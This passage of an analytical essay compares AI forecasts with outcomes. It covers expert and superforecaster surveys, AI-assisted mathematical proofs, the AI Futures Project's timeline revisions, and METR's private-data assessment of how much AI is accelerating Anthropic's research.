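These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, which raised nearly every measure at once. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score rises from 10 to 20 per cent in a year, adding another ten points gives a forecast of 30 per cent for the next year, while doubling it again gives 40.

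Forecasters were right to expect little change in GDP and employment, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI. These results are consistent because world output is more than $100 trillion a year, and $100 billion of revenue is less than 0.1 per cent of that. AI companies could beat every revenue forecast for another year or two without any visible effect on growth.

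Todd chose which forecasts to compare and scored his own among them, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he admits errors that reflect badly on his own forecasting, and the benchmark results are public. The comparison is good evidence that superforecasters' skill at forecasting geopolitics did not carry over to AI benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about extinction. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected AI to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100. Their low estimates of extinction risk came from what they thought such AI would do, and they could still be right about that even if they expected every benchmark result several years too late.

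### The case of mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November and was also found with AI.

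The researchers on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had been more optimistic, but they disagreed widely. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI a 30 per cent chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 81 per cent or more. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, a forecast of 30 per cent now scores 0.49 and one of 81 per cent scores 0.04.

The early date is more informative than the result alone. If each forecaster thought the chance was the same every year for fifteen years, someone at 30 per cent would have given a solution within the first year and a half a 3.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^0.1), and someone at 81 per cent would have given it 15 per cent (1 − 0.19^0.1). The result was therefore about 4.4 times as probable on the optimist's view, and someone who had thought the two equally credible would now be about 81 per cent confident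 in the optimist. But the result also surprised the optimist, Todd, who had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The proofs count most against the view that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. Todd had held a milder version, expecting a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The proofs also count against those "paradigm shift advocates" who thought that existing methods could not produce original reasoning. They weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow feedback much less. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so on their account mathematics is more like chess, where AI learned fast, than like driving or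 medicine.

The length of software task that AI can handle depends heavily on how easy the results are to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes a forecaster's account of underestimating this effect. The forecaster had expected that, when results were easy and cheap to check, AI would handle tasks about four times as long as on METR's usual test, but the ratio now appears to be about 20. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, AI manages only a half or a third of the length it manages on METR's test. The length AI can handle therefore differs by a factor of roughly 40 to 60 between these two kinds of software task.

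Cunningham and colleagues had this pattern in mind when they called a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one. The mathematics results don't show whether AI can choose good experiments when nobody will know for months if the choice was right, or whether skill at proofs will spread to such work. An expert who expects a fast takeoff and one who expects AI to excel only where answers are easy to check can both cite the Riemann hypothesis as support.

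### Movement on the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first questions in the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), and agriculture is at level 9. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

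| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages cover only people who answered both times. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because superforecasters moved twice as far as experts did, and the two groups' forecasts for 2040 are now almost identical. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. The two groups that follow AI closely grew closer to each other and further from the public, as one would expect if new evidence mainly reached people who were looking for it.

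Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. After the same nine months of news, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one.

The higher averages also don't show a move towards *AI 2027*. The experts' most common choice was electricity, the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor make. The average expert gives it a 35 per cent chance, and gives levels 9 and 10 a combined 35 per cent. A typical panellist therefore thinks that a normal technology and something far larger are about equally likely.

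Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. The survey asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches 50 per cent around 2057. This is when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (80 per cent of 62.5 is 50), interpolating between their medians of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

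The panel's forecasts can go out of date quickly. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took a person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The panellists also answered before the mathematical proofs and before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its dates in November.

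### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates in both directions since it published *AI 2027*.

| Published | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is late 2029 | A new model |
| April 2026 | The same median moves to mid-2028 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New evidence on how much AI speeds up coding |
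| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

AI that can replace every AI researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which only has to be more useful than a company's human programmers. The team now expects the harder milestone to arrive earlier than it predicted in April for the Automated Coder.

Some of the April revision came from measurements. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added newly tested models and a revised version of METR's task-length data, and Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the ability he thought full coding automation would require, from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year, because a new Anthropic model impressed him. That change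 shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months at four months per doubling. Someone less impressed by the same model could have accepted every measurement and still kept a later date.

The team also compares real progress with the pace in its scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July a preliminary figure was 75 per cent, and the August estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. In the scenario, the takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives new dates:

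| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This is a simple extension, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. The overall percentage also mixes different quantities. Revenue has run ahead of the scenario, but the estimated speed-up of AI research, which matters most for takeoff, had the poorest result. In February it was improving at only about 17 per cent of the predicted pace, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting speed-up.

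In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's 80 per cent share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) This speed-up came five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before the estimate, even the most aggressive version of the team's own model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

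The team extrapolated the new data in several ways. The trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, the trend in how much faster staff say they work gave mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gave late 2027. When the team kept only the runs of its old model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The team also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. For all these forecasts, it assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

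Much of the data behind the similar dates comes from one company, Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. An error in how Anthropic measures its AI models, or habitual exaggeration by its staff, could affect several methods at once. The team could not determine why its earlier model had been wrong. When an observation is very unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong, and METR's estimate has a wide margin of error.

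Other people who accept METR's findings have drawn different conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He adds that some people are overreacting and that others are only now making changes they should have made months ago. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all went the same way, which is some evidence that the team was too slow, because a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. The evidence is weak, though, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

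Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project now differ modestly about 2027. Ajeya Cotra has also changed her view a lot. Her 2020 model put AGI at around 2050, and in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in at least two years. All three already thought that automated research could lead to an explosion of progress, and were waiting to see whether it had begun. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had identified this as a crux that data could settle, and evidence that AI was helping researchers much more than expected would have made its timeline much shorter. Such evidence narrows disagreement between people who agree on what it would mean, but someone who thinks the real obstacles are outside the laboratory has less reason to change their view.

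### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when outside experts see a developer's private data. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records and data on how employees use AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

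The public part of the case uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

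In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic having made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Private data on unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with only public information could therefore reasonably have doubted an acceleration that people inside the company could see.

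Even public data show some acceleration. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures of capability, but it seemed to come from reasoning models, which developers introduced in 2024. Such a new method can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. METR attributes most of the present speed-up to AI, but its reasons are among the things Anthropic removed.

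Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full data, explains why AI would have to speed up researchers' work far more than twofold to double overall progress. Better models come from both computing power and software. If software normally accounts for half to two thirds of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total. If people and chips for experiments matter equally in software research, human work has to speed up by roughly the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a four- to ninefold speed-up, then raises this to about tenfold because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

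However, staff reports are not independent proof. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said its conclusion lacked adequate support, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and asked questions that were too coarse. Faster coding can also speed up research only so much. If half of a researcher's work is coding and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding will only double the researcher's output. Kwa has published an estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, but warns that others at METR disagree with the estimate's assumptions and conclusion.

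Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most. The redactions need not have biased the result, because METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say when a finding depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

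People who saw the same data still disagreed. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that progress had roughly doubled. METR and Anthropic disagreed more sharply. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, though less than twofold. In the confidential version, Anthropic put the factor just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators.

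The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for a dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed. The two organisations had most of the same numbers and similar views of the immediate danger, but they disagreed about how to describe a borderline result.

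Unequal access to evidence therefore explains part of the disagreement over takeoff speed. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration but changed their minds after seeing the private data. Outsiders already had weaker evidence, since people at the leading companies had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up. Many outsiders discounted these statements because the companies benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough. As with Aumann's theorem, knowing another person's estimate helps only if one trusts how that person reached it.

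Private data could do much less to narrow the dispute over economic effects. Anthropic's training records contain no evidence of how quickly a hospital will reorganise its work or a legislature will change a licensing law.

### Observations that separate the positions

An observation helps settle a disagreement only if the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand. The table applies this test to the three main variables.

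| Variable | Fits nearly every position | Would separate the positions |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | Higher benchmark scores, more computer-written code, one doubling in the pace of progress | Further acceleration without faster growth in chips, and equal gains on work that is hard to check |
| Actor count | Public models from several companies with similar scores | The gap between companies' best internal models, and whether it grows |
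| Deployment pace | Little change so far in GDP and employment | How fast use and output per worker rise once a capable product is on sale |

**Takeoff speed.** Current data cannot distinguish the start of an explosion from what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, but data from next year might. Lifland and colleagues considered a scenario in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The excess over 1 would then have grown 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it grew 3.5-fold again, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast by May 2027. In a growth spurt, the speed-up would stay near 1.7 or fall. With a margin of error proportionally as wide as METR's current one, the estimate would range from about 2.2 to 5.2 for an explosion and from 1.1 to 2.6 for a growth spurt. These ranges hardly overlap, so even a rough repetition of the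 study could help distinguish the two.

Measurement could get worse in the meantime, because Anthropic's best models already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks in its index. Understanding AI, a newsletter, described the same problem when an earlier Anthropic model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's test. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but the test could not show by how much, so an apparent acceleration might have been a statistical artefact. The tasks were also well defined and easy to check, a limitation shared by METR's study, whose estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The study found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". If AI started to make such contributions, that would be evidence against the view that research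 judgement will remain a bottleneck, whereas another record on a coding test would not.

**Actor count.** A close race among public models is consistent with both a crowded field and a single leader with a much better private model. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. If every leading developer gave an auditor the same kind of dates and scores, outsiders could learn how far ahead the leader was without seeing anyone's methods. METR's lower estimate for all developers is weak evidence of who is ahead. It might mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its rivals, but both explanations METR gives for it are about measurement.

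**Deployment pace.** Flat employment figures will remain consistent with both sides' forecasts for some time, because the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen inside a company. The share of work done with AI should distinguish the forecasts sooner. Todd expects AI to be used for 12 per cent of tasks by 2027, while the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected about 10 per cent of working hours in 2030. Testing these forecasts against each other would require a common measure. The strongest test would require AI that can do most office work reliably. If such AI were on sale for five years and American productivity still grew at about 1 per cent a year, the AI Futures Project would have been wrong about adoption, even if it had been right about the technology. If most companies reorganised around it within two years, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will take decades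 would be very hard to defend.
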